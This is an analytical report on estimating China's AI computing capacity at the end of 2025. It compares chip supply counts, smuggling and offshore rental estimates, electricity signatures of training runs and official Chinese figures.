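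Slow chips also make large training runs harder, because more of them have to be connected. A run that needs 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s. H20s are good for inference, which doesn't need such large clusters, so a stock of them is weak evidence that a country can do a large training run.

Most Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips for training and increasingly use Chinese ones for inference, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a *Financial Times* report republished by The Irish Times. Huawei had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to improve its Ascend chips and software for training. If they succeed, the same chips could support larger training runs without any change in sales or customs records.

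### Chinese companies training abroad

Remote access, more than anything else, lets companies in one country use chips located in another. The Irish Times reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia in 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge. Offshore training had increased steadily since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20. Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, which was legal at the time.

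DeepSeek was an exception, training in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the export bans. China's limits on moving private data abroad also keep some training in China, since a developer that customises a model with a Chinese client's data has to do so there.

These arrangements vary greatly in size. In the hard-drive case of March 2025, four engineers rented about 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia, according to Asia Times. If each server held eight H100s, they could complete a training run of 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, about a fortieth of the 100,000-chip example.

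A year later, ByteDance was planning a much larger cluster for AI research and development with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The article also mentions "500" Blackwell GPUs, which are presumably racks, since 500 racks of 72 chips make 36,000. The cluster would have about 90,000 H100e, enough for 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

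But Aolani said it was running only about $100 million of hardware at the time, or 4% of the planned value. An analyst who counted the full cluster in March 2026 would have counted mostly chips that weren't there yet. ByteDance could also use some of the chips for inference, as Chinese companies serve overseas customers from Southeast Asia.

The next table shows which records would contain traces of the full cluster.

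| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Exporters' customs data | Servers sent to Malaysia |
| Malaysian electricity meters | About 75 MW of IT power, or 98 MW for the facility |
| Chip ownership data | A purchase by a cloud company based outside China |
| Chinese customs and electricity data | Nothing |
| American remote-access licences | ByteDance's use of the chips, if the supplier applies |

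The cluster is about 120 times the size threshold for a licence under the American rule of November 2026, so the rule should cover it unless ByteDance uses the chips only for recommender systems. Malaysian authorities had little reason to ask about the tenant. In 2025 the trade ministry said that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

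Company accounts can help estimate how much computing a company rented, if it has to publish them. MiniMax rented all its research computing, and at Denain and Wu's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the $141 million it spent would pay for 5,400 to 10,700 H800s running all year. The spending figure doesn't show which country those chips were in. Customs data won't show this either, because the finished model that the developer brings home is only a file.

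### The power pattern of a training run

Measuring electricity use in enough detail can sometimes reveal training directly. In a typical large run, each chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results and update the model before starting again. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports measurements of this cycle from racks of H100s in a real training job. The chips drew near-maximum power while calculating and near-idle power while exchanging results.

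Because all the chips do this together, the site's total power rises and falls. Each cycle can last from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job. In the measured example, most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a 2025 modelling study, puts the calculating phase at 55–80% of each cycle. Training also pauses periodically to save a copy of the model, which causes another steep drop in power.

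In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the chips alone are rated at 70 MW. If their power falls by 30% during each exchange, as Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulations, the site's demand swings by 21 MW. If it falls almost to idle, the swing could approach 70 MW. Inference doesn't produce similar swings, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Users' requests arrive at different times, so the chips don't all speed up and slow down together.

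### Who could see it

Ordinary electricity records are too coarse to show the cycle. Utilities typically compare planned and actual use over 5 to 15 minutes, and a five-minute average covers 300 one-second cycles. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter at the site needs to take at least two readings per second. At that rate, their method detected at least 96% of simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with only 33% at one reading per second.

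The simulated training run used 90% of the computers' peak power, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect a run that used a tenth of a busy cloud site. Some inference, such as processing a large batch of documents in regular steps, could also trigger false alarms, as could the chips' own power controls.

Measurements on a real grid show the promise of the approach and its main weakness. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) investigates swings of 10 to 15 MW on a Virginia transmission line in July 2025. Engineers first suspected that a line failure had made the grid unstable, but they used sensors at nearby substations to trace the swings to a single 100 MW data centre, where the same pattern had appeared before the failure.

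The sensors showed which site caused the swings but not what its computers were doing, and the paper doesn't identify the work as AI training. The frequency of the swings also changed over the year, from 0.7 cycles per second in summer 2024 to mostly 0.2, with some time at 0.4. Different computing jobs could explain this, but so could changes in equipment or in how the operator ran the site.

The size of the swings wouldn't reveal the size of a run either. If the computers were H100s in training, a 10–15 MW swing could come from 14,000 chips dropping almost to zero power or 71,000 dropping by 30%. A 100 MW site couldn't power 71,000 of them.

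The signal also fades with distance. The power station nearest the Virginia data centre showed no relevant response, because the network had spread the swings over many lines. A utility with sensors next to the site could detect such a pattern, but a foreign analyst without access to those sensors probably couldn't.

Other equipment can also cause power swings. Yazdanpanah (2025) described an oscillation of about 50 MW at a large electricity user in Texas, at about 23 cycles per second, far faster than the cycle Choukse and colleagues measured. The presentation offered only speculation about the cause.

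Inspectors with access to the computers could tell much more reliably whether they were being used for training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on a chip's power supply and took 10 million readings per second. In tests on 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program, they distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This method could help verify an agreement that allows inspectors inside, but it can't help them find a site.

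Grid operators may collect more detailed data on large computing sites to keep the grid stable. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest-level alert about these sites, according to Cuthrell (2026). In some incidents, more than 1,000 MW of demand had disappeared within seconds. The Energy Systems Integration Group's summary of a report on such disturbances calls for high-resolution meters at each large site. Those meters could also record training cycles, but utilities would have to agree to share the data.

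### Smoothing the load

The same concern about the grid gives developers a reason to remove the swings. Choukse and colleagues, who include engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compare three ways of doing so:

| Method | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Gives chips extra calculations during pauses | Wasted energy and up to 5% slower training |
| Power floor in the chip | Stops power from falling below a set level | About 10.5% more energy in one simulation |
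| Batteries in the racks | Charge during pauses and discharge during calculations | Extra equipment |

The power floor can't remove the pattern completely, because Nvidia's GB200 allows a floor of at most 90% of the chip's rated power, while short peaks can reach 110%. Batteries can make demand almost flat when measured from outside the site. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips, which requires access to the site.

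Companies have already begun smoothing their power loads. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the company uses a software method on real training jobs. Oracle considers Nvidia's built-in smoothing impractical in the long term because it wears out in one or two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, however, call its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a chip.

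A steady load is poor evidence that a site isn't training a model, because the owner may have smoothed the load, possibly just to satisfy the utility. Smoothing can also distort chip-count estimates. If a power floor raises a site's energy use by 10.5%, an analyst who doesn't know about it will overestimate the number of chips by about the same proportion.

### Training across several sites

All of these methods become less informative if one run uses several sites. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough computing: "We had to go to multicluster training" (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). The clusters may have been close together, so this doesn't show that developers can spread a run across a continent without losing much speed.

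The largest known site doesn't set a firm limit on the largest training run, because several sites can work on one run together. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each could complete ten separate runs of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or a single run ten times that size if they worked together as efficiently as one cluster. An analyst who assumed that each site worked alone could underestimate the largest possible run tenfold. Adding all ten together would overestimate it if their connections were slow or they belonged to competitors. Sites of this size are also near the limit of what analysts can find in satellite images.

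Linked sites may leave a different trace in electricity data, because their power should rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose looking for this in the one-second readings that grid operators already collect at substations. Their index measures how much of the variation the sites share. If all N sites vary equally and every pair has the same correlation, ρ, the index is:

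SI = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

For three sites, the index is 0.33 if they are uncorrelated, 0.67 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. An alarm sounds if the index stays high for long enough.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated grid with three data centres. They assume that exchanges between chips last 10 to 30 seconds, but Choukse and colleagues measured a real training job with much faster cycles, which one-second readings would mostly miss. Chaudhary and colleagues also expect power to rise during the exchanges, whereas the measurements show it falling. The direction matters less than the speed, because power use at the sites would still rise and fall together.

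The method also requires one observer to have data from every site. A national grid operator might have that for sites in its own country, but not for a run split between Johor and Shenzhen. Developers can also let sites work more independently and combine their results less often. Choukse and colleagues note that this avoids the synchronised swings but can make training less effective. If developers overcome that problem, analysts will be even less likely to recognise a multi-site run from its electricity use.

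## Combining the evidence: China's capacity at the end of 2025

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's AI computing capacity. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that China had obtained, and his colleague Nick Corvino inferred the total from the computing that Chinese AI models need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and they compared results only after finishing. However, Corvino's total depends almost entirely on one assumption about how many of China's chips sit idle, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the figure.

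### Adding up the supply

The last column of this table shows how much each source of chips adds to the uncertainty of the total. It compares the squares of the interval widths because independent errors add as squares.

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% interval | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 43% |
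| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 9% |
| Inside China | 1,819,000 | | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 47% |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Rented chips contribute the most uncertainty to the total, slightly more than smuggled ones. For chips inside China, smuggling accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty.

ChinaTalk's interval for the total is probably too wide. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.82 million, which is almost exactly the published range. But the four estimates are unlikely to all be far too low or all be far too high. If their errors are unrelated, the 90% interval is roughly 2.2 to 4 million for the total and 1.4 to 2.7 million for the chips inside China.

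Huawei supplied 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China. Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, together sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but these come to only 204,000 H100e. Some of their figures stop at June 2025, which makes the count slightly too low for the end of the year. Zakaria also didn't subtract chips that had burned out, which inflates the count. A bigger risk is that Huawei's Ascend 910C may be no faster at 8 bits than at 16, which would reduce the domestic total by about 250,000 H100e.

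### Chips rented abroad

Zakaria estimated remote access with a simulation. He assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, including clusters for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. A ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor contributed the most uncertainty. He added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, using tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the result to allow for unreported access. That multiplier is a judgement, much like the detection rate in the smuggling models.

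A later analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper limit is based on the computing left over after American AI developers have rented theirs, and is far above anything reported. According to the analysis, the figure is likely to be near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

Malaysia's data centres offer a rough check on Zakaria's million H100e. The country had 860 to 1,000 MW of capacity at the end of 2025, and about half of its capacity serves the Chinese market, according to a later industry estimate. Half of the 2025 capacity could run about 400,000 to 600,000 H100e if every chip was a B200, and fewer if some were older or if part of the power went to ordinary computing. At least 400,000 of Zakaria's million would therefore have to be in other countries. That is possible, but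 it's a lot, given that reporters have found more of this computing in Malaysia than anywhere else.

The figure could also be too high for the end of 2025 because some of the projects in the news were only plans at the time. ByteDance's cluster with Aolani Cloud, for example, was still mostly not running in March 2026.

### Working backwards from demand

Corvino estimated how many chips Chinese AI services keep busy, then scaled up to allow for idle ones.

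| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inference at any moment | Sum of estimated uses | 237,000 H100e |
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 / 0.55 | 431,000 H100e |
| Training in a year | Sum of estimated runs | 298 million H100e-hours |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million / 2,336 hours | 128,000 H100e |
| Minimum installed | Inference plus training | 558,000 H100e |
| All chips | 558,000 / 0.20 | 2.8 million H100e |

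Business use is the largest inference category, at about 50,000 H100e. OpenAI had disclosed that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Corvino assumed that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, so these customers needed at least 41,000 H100e. He added guesses for other American suppliers and put Chinese business use at 40% of the American total.

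Other categories are less certain. He estimated 30,000 H100e for the systems that recommend videos and products, and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, though he was least confident in the second number. He estimated that 300 million casual chatbot users needed only about 1,000 H100e, assuming 1,000 tokens each per day. At the rate he used for businesses, they would need nearly 16,000. Casual users may get smaller, cheaper models, but a gap that large shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of rate.

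For training, Corvino started with the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised that by half, assuming that Chinese developers understate how much computing they use, and estimated how many training runs large companies, smaller ones and state bodies carry out each year. The annual total equals about 71 runs of V3's adjusted size. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives the 2,336 hours in the table.

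The final step divides the preceding result by 20%, which multiplies it by five. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and from what he called the common range of 10% to 30%. The total is 1.9 million H100e at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

### Why the matching totals prove little

Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e he divides by 20% already includes idle chips. Averaged over the year, about 237,000 H100e are in use for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.36 million H100e, about half his result.

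His division would be right if 20% were the share of chips installed and available for work. In that case, 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. But a three-month installation delay would leave only about a quarter of the stock idle, even if the stock was growing 3.3-fold a year. If a quarter were idle, his demand figures would imply a stock of about 750,000 H100e.

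Reports from China also make so much idle hardware hard to believe. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes computing shortages that were holding back Chinese developers in 2026. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official utilisation rate of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities. This rate can't replace the 20%, because the announcement doesn't define utilisation and the rate covers ordinary computing as well as AI. But it also suggests that less hardware is idle.

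Token counts suggest an error in the opposite direction. A Chinese government survey put the country's 2025 use at about 21,100 trillion tokens, according to *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026). At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would keep 3 million H100e busy all year, compared with Corvino's estimate of 237,000 for all inference. By March 2026 daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, according to *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). A reader told ChinaTalk that this would imply 7.3 million H100e.

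The reader's arithmetic is right, but the answer must be too high, because it would require more than a third of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The average Chinese token must therefore need far less computing than Corvino's rate assumes. Nobody can convert the official token count into a number of chips without knowing which models produced the tokens.

The totals also cover different chips. Corvino's result is a stock of purchased chips, so it should be compared with the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counted inside China, plus any chips that Chinese firms own abroad. Zakaria's 2.8 million total isn't comparable because it includes rented chips. Corvino warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancel out. The demand-side method shows that China needs at least several hundred thousand H100e to provide the services it does, but this adds little to a supply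 count that is already much higher.

### China's official figures

The figure of 1.59 million petaFLOPS that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk comes from China's National Data Administration. The agency's annual report on digital development, published in June 2026, gives the figure at 16-bit precision, according to Xinhua's *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). That is equivalent to about 1.61 million H100s.

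The 1,590 EFLOPS figure (one EFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS) covers "intelligent computing", the official term for AI hardware, and evidently only what is inside China. The National Data Administration's report from a year earlier, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gives 280 EFLOPS for all computing, measured at 32 bits. Because the two figures differ in scope and precision, dividing one by the other does not show that capacity grew nearly sixfold in 2025.

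The next table lists the official figures for AI computing alone. Only the December 2025 figure has a stated precision, so the conversions for other dates assume 16 bits.

| Date | EFLOPS | Equivalent in H100s | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | Industry ministry |
| End of September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.07 million | Calculated from a later growth rate |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | National Data Administration |
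| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | Industry ministry |
| End of June 2026 | 2,400 | 2.43 million | National Data Administration |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | Official at a state research centre |

The June 2025 figure comes from *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). The National Data Administration gave nearly the same number that August, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). A year later the two bodies' figures differed by 10%, and the Internet Info Agency (2026) reported the administration's, which was the higher. The September 2026 figure and the 146% annual growth rate used for the calculated figure come from 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026).

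According to these figures, China added the equivalent of 811,000 H100s in the second half of 2025. Half of Epoch AI's annual estimates for Huawei, Cambricon and smuggling comes to about 520,000. The gap may exist because operators switched on chips they had bought earlier, or because the estimates miss some production. Officials may also have begun counting facilities they had previously left out, in which case part of the reported increase was not new capacity.

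The government apparently can't observe all of this hardware directly. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reports that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOPS in December 2025, about 54% of the total claimed for that month. The rest must come from other records, such as figures submitted by companies or local governments, and local governments may have reasons to report high numbers.

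A commercial estimate is somewhat lower. The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9%, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, or 1.39 million H100s if the figure is also for 16-bit precision. In February 2025, Gu (2025) reported that their forecast for that year was only 1,037 EFLOPS. The newer figure is very close to the 1.37 million H100e that China bought legally or made itself in Zakaria's count. A survey of the server market could easily miss smuggled chips, which would explain the match.

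### The electricity each total implies

The chips in China need a lot of power for the computing they provide. This calculation uses the earlier power figures for the H100, H20 and B200. It assumes that A100s, A800s, Huawei's 910B and the smaller makers' chips draw as much power as H20s, and that the 910C and AMD's MI308X draw as much as H100s. On those assumptions, the 1.82 million H100e inside China need about 6.1 GW of facility power, or 3,300 watts per H100e, which is more than twice the world average.

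| Estimate | H100e | TWh a year if all H100s | TWh a year with China's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 1.61 million | 19 | 33 |
| Zakaria, inside China | 1.82 million | 21 | 37 |
| Corvino, central | 2.8 million | 32 | 57 |
| Corvino, upper end | 5.6 million | 65 | 115 |

These amounts assume a 70% load factor and that every chip is in China. All of them are too small to be ruled out using total national electricity consumption. Service industries alone used 1,994 TWh in 2025, according to China Information News, and 37 TWh would be less than 2% of that.

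The official category for "internet data services" is more useful. Its consumption in October 2025 works out at about 7.35 TWh, or 87 TWh at an annual rate. If all of that went to AI, it could power 4.2 million H100e with China's mix of chips. If the operators report under this heading, the statistic could rule out 5.6 million busy chips, but not 5.6 million chips with nine-tenths of them idle, as Corvino's upper figure assumes. It is consistent with all the totals between 1.6 and 2.8 million.

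### Combining sources that share inputs

Chinese customers owned 1.12 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and most of these are probably in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives another estimate of the total inside China, 1.78 million, which is 2% below Zakaria's 1.82 million.

This match is also weak confirmation, because Zakaria took his figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, and these make up 64% of his total for chips inside China. Both smuggling estimates also use the CNAS figures for 2024. The parts agree less well than the totals. Zakaria counts about 250,000 H100e more in legal and domestic chips, mainly because he includes more Chinese makers and older A100s, while Epoch AI counts about 210,000 H100e more in smuggled chips.

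If two estimates are equally uncertain, with a standard error of σ each, the error of their average is:

Error = σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two estimates' errors. Averaging reduces the error by 29% if the errors are unrelated, by only 5% if ρ is 0.8, and not at all if one estimate is copied from the other. An analyst should therefore trace each figure to its origin before counting how many sources agree. For Huawei's chips, Zakaria, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis are close to being one source.

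Combining components from the two estimates is usually better than averaging their totals. Zakaria's list of Chinese makers is more complete, so an analyst can use it for domestic chips. Epoch AI's smuggling model adds a list of known cases, so its estimate can replace Zakaria's. Averaging the two smuggling figures would give the CNAS assumptions extra weight.

An analyst also has to count each chip in only one category. Megaspeed's missing chips, about 111,000 H100e, may have gone to China or may still be in Southeast Asia, serving Chinese customers remotely. If an analyst counts them both as smuggled chips and as rented capacity, the total will be about 111,000 H100e too high.

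Adding a newly discovered smuggling case to an existing estimate can also count the same chips twice. When the Supermicro indictment became public, Zakaria raised his median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The increase of 72,000 was about half of the 141,000 H100e that Epoch AI attributes to the alleged scheme. Adding the full 141,000 would have ignored the undetected smuggling that his earlier estimate already included.

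### The total after later evidence

The revised estimate below keeps the same date, the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | April 2026 count | Revised | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 463,000 | 463,000 | Unchanged |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 904,000 | Unchanged |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 660,000 | Epoch AI's later model |
| Inside China | 1.82 million | 2.03 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 850,000 | Midpoint of 670,000 and 1,026,000 |
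| Total | 2.85 million | 2.88 million | |

If the errors are unrelated, the 90% interval is about 1.5 to 3 million H100e for chips inside China and 2.3 to 4.2 million for the total. The central estimate of the total hardly changes, but more of it is now inside China. The midpoint for rented chips is a compromise between two analyses that probably rely on many of the same press reports, so it deserves no more confidence than either one.

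The official figure of 1.61 million is about a fifth below the revised number inside China. Smuggled chips missing from official returns, or chips that weren't running yet, could explain the difference. The official figure doesn't justify lowering the estimate much, but it makes a number near 3 million less likely.

The later allegation about Megaspeed's network and the rack found in Shanghai do not change the central smuggling figure, for the reasons given earlier. This estimate excludes the official totals for June and September 2026 because they include chips that operators installed after 2025.

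Those later totals do help test Corvino's method. He calculated that China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of 2026 if inference demand grew fivefold that year. Daily token use in March was already about 2.4 times the 2025 average, and by July a government spokesperson put it at several hundred trillion, according to Global Times. Yet official computing capacity grew only 63% in the first nine months of 2026. Operators evidently served many more tokens without adding chips in proportion.

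ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later restated the newsletter's result as 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e and warned that a single total hides differences in quality. Of the revised 2.03 million H100e inside China, smuggled chips and H800s supply about 776,000 and Huawei's 910C about 499,000. The remaining 750,000 or so come from H20s, older Nvidia chips and weaker Chinese models, which are much harder to combine into a large training run.
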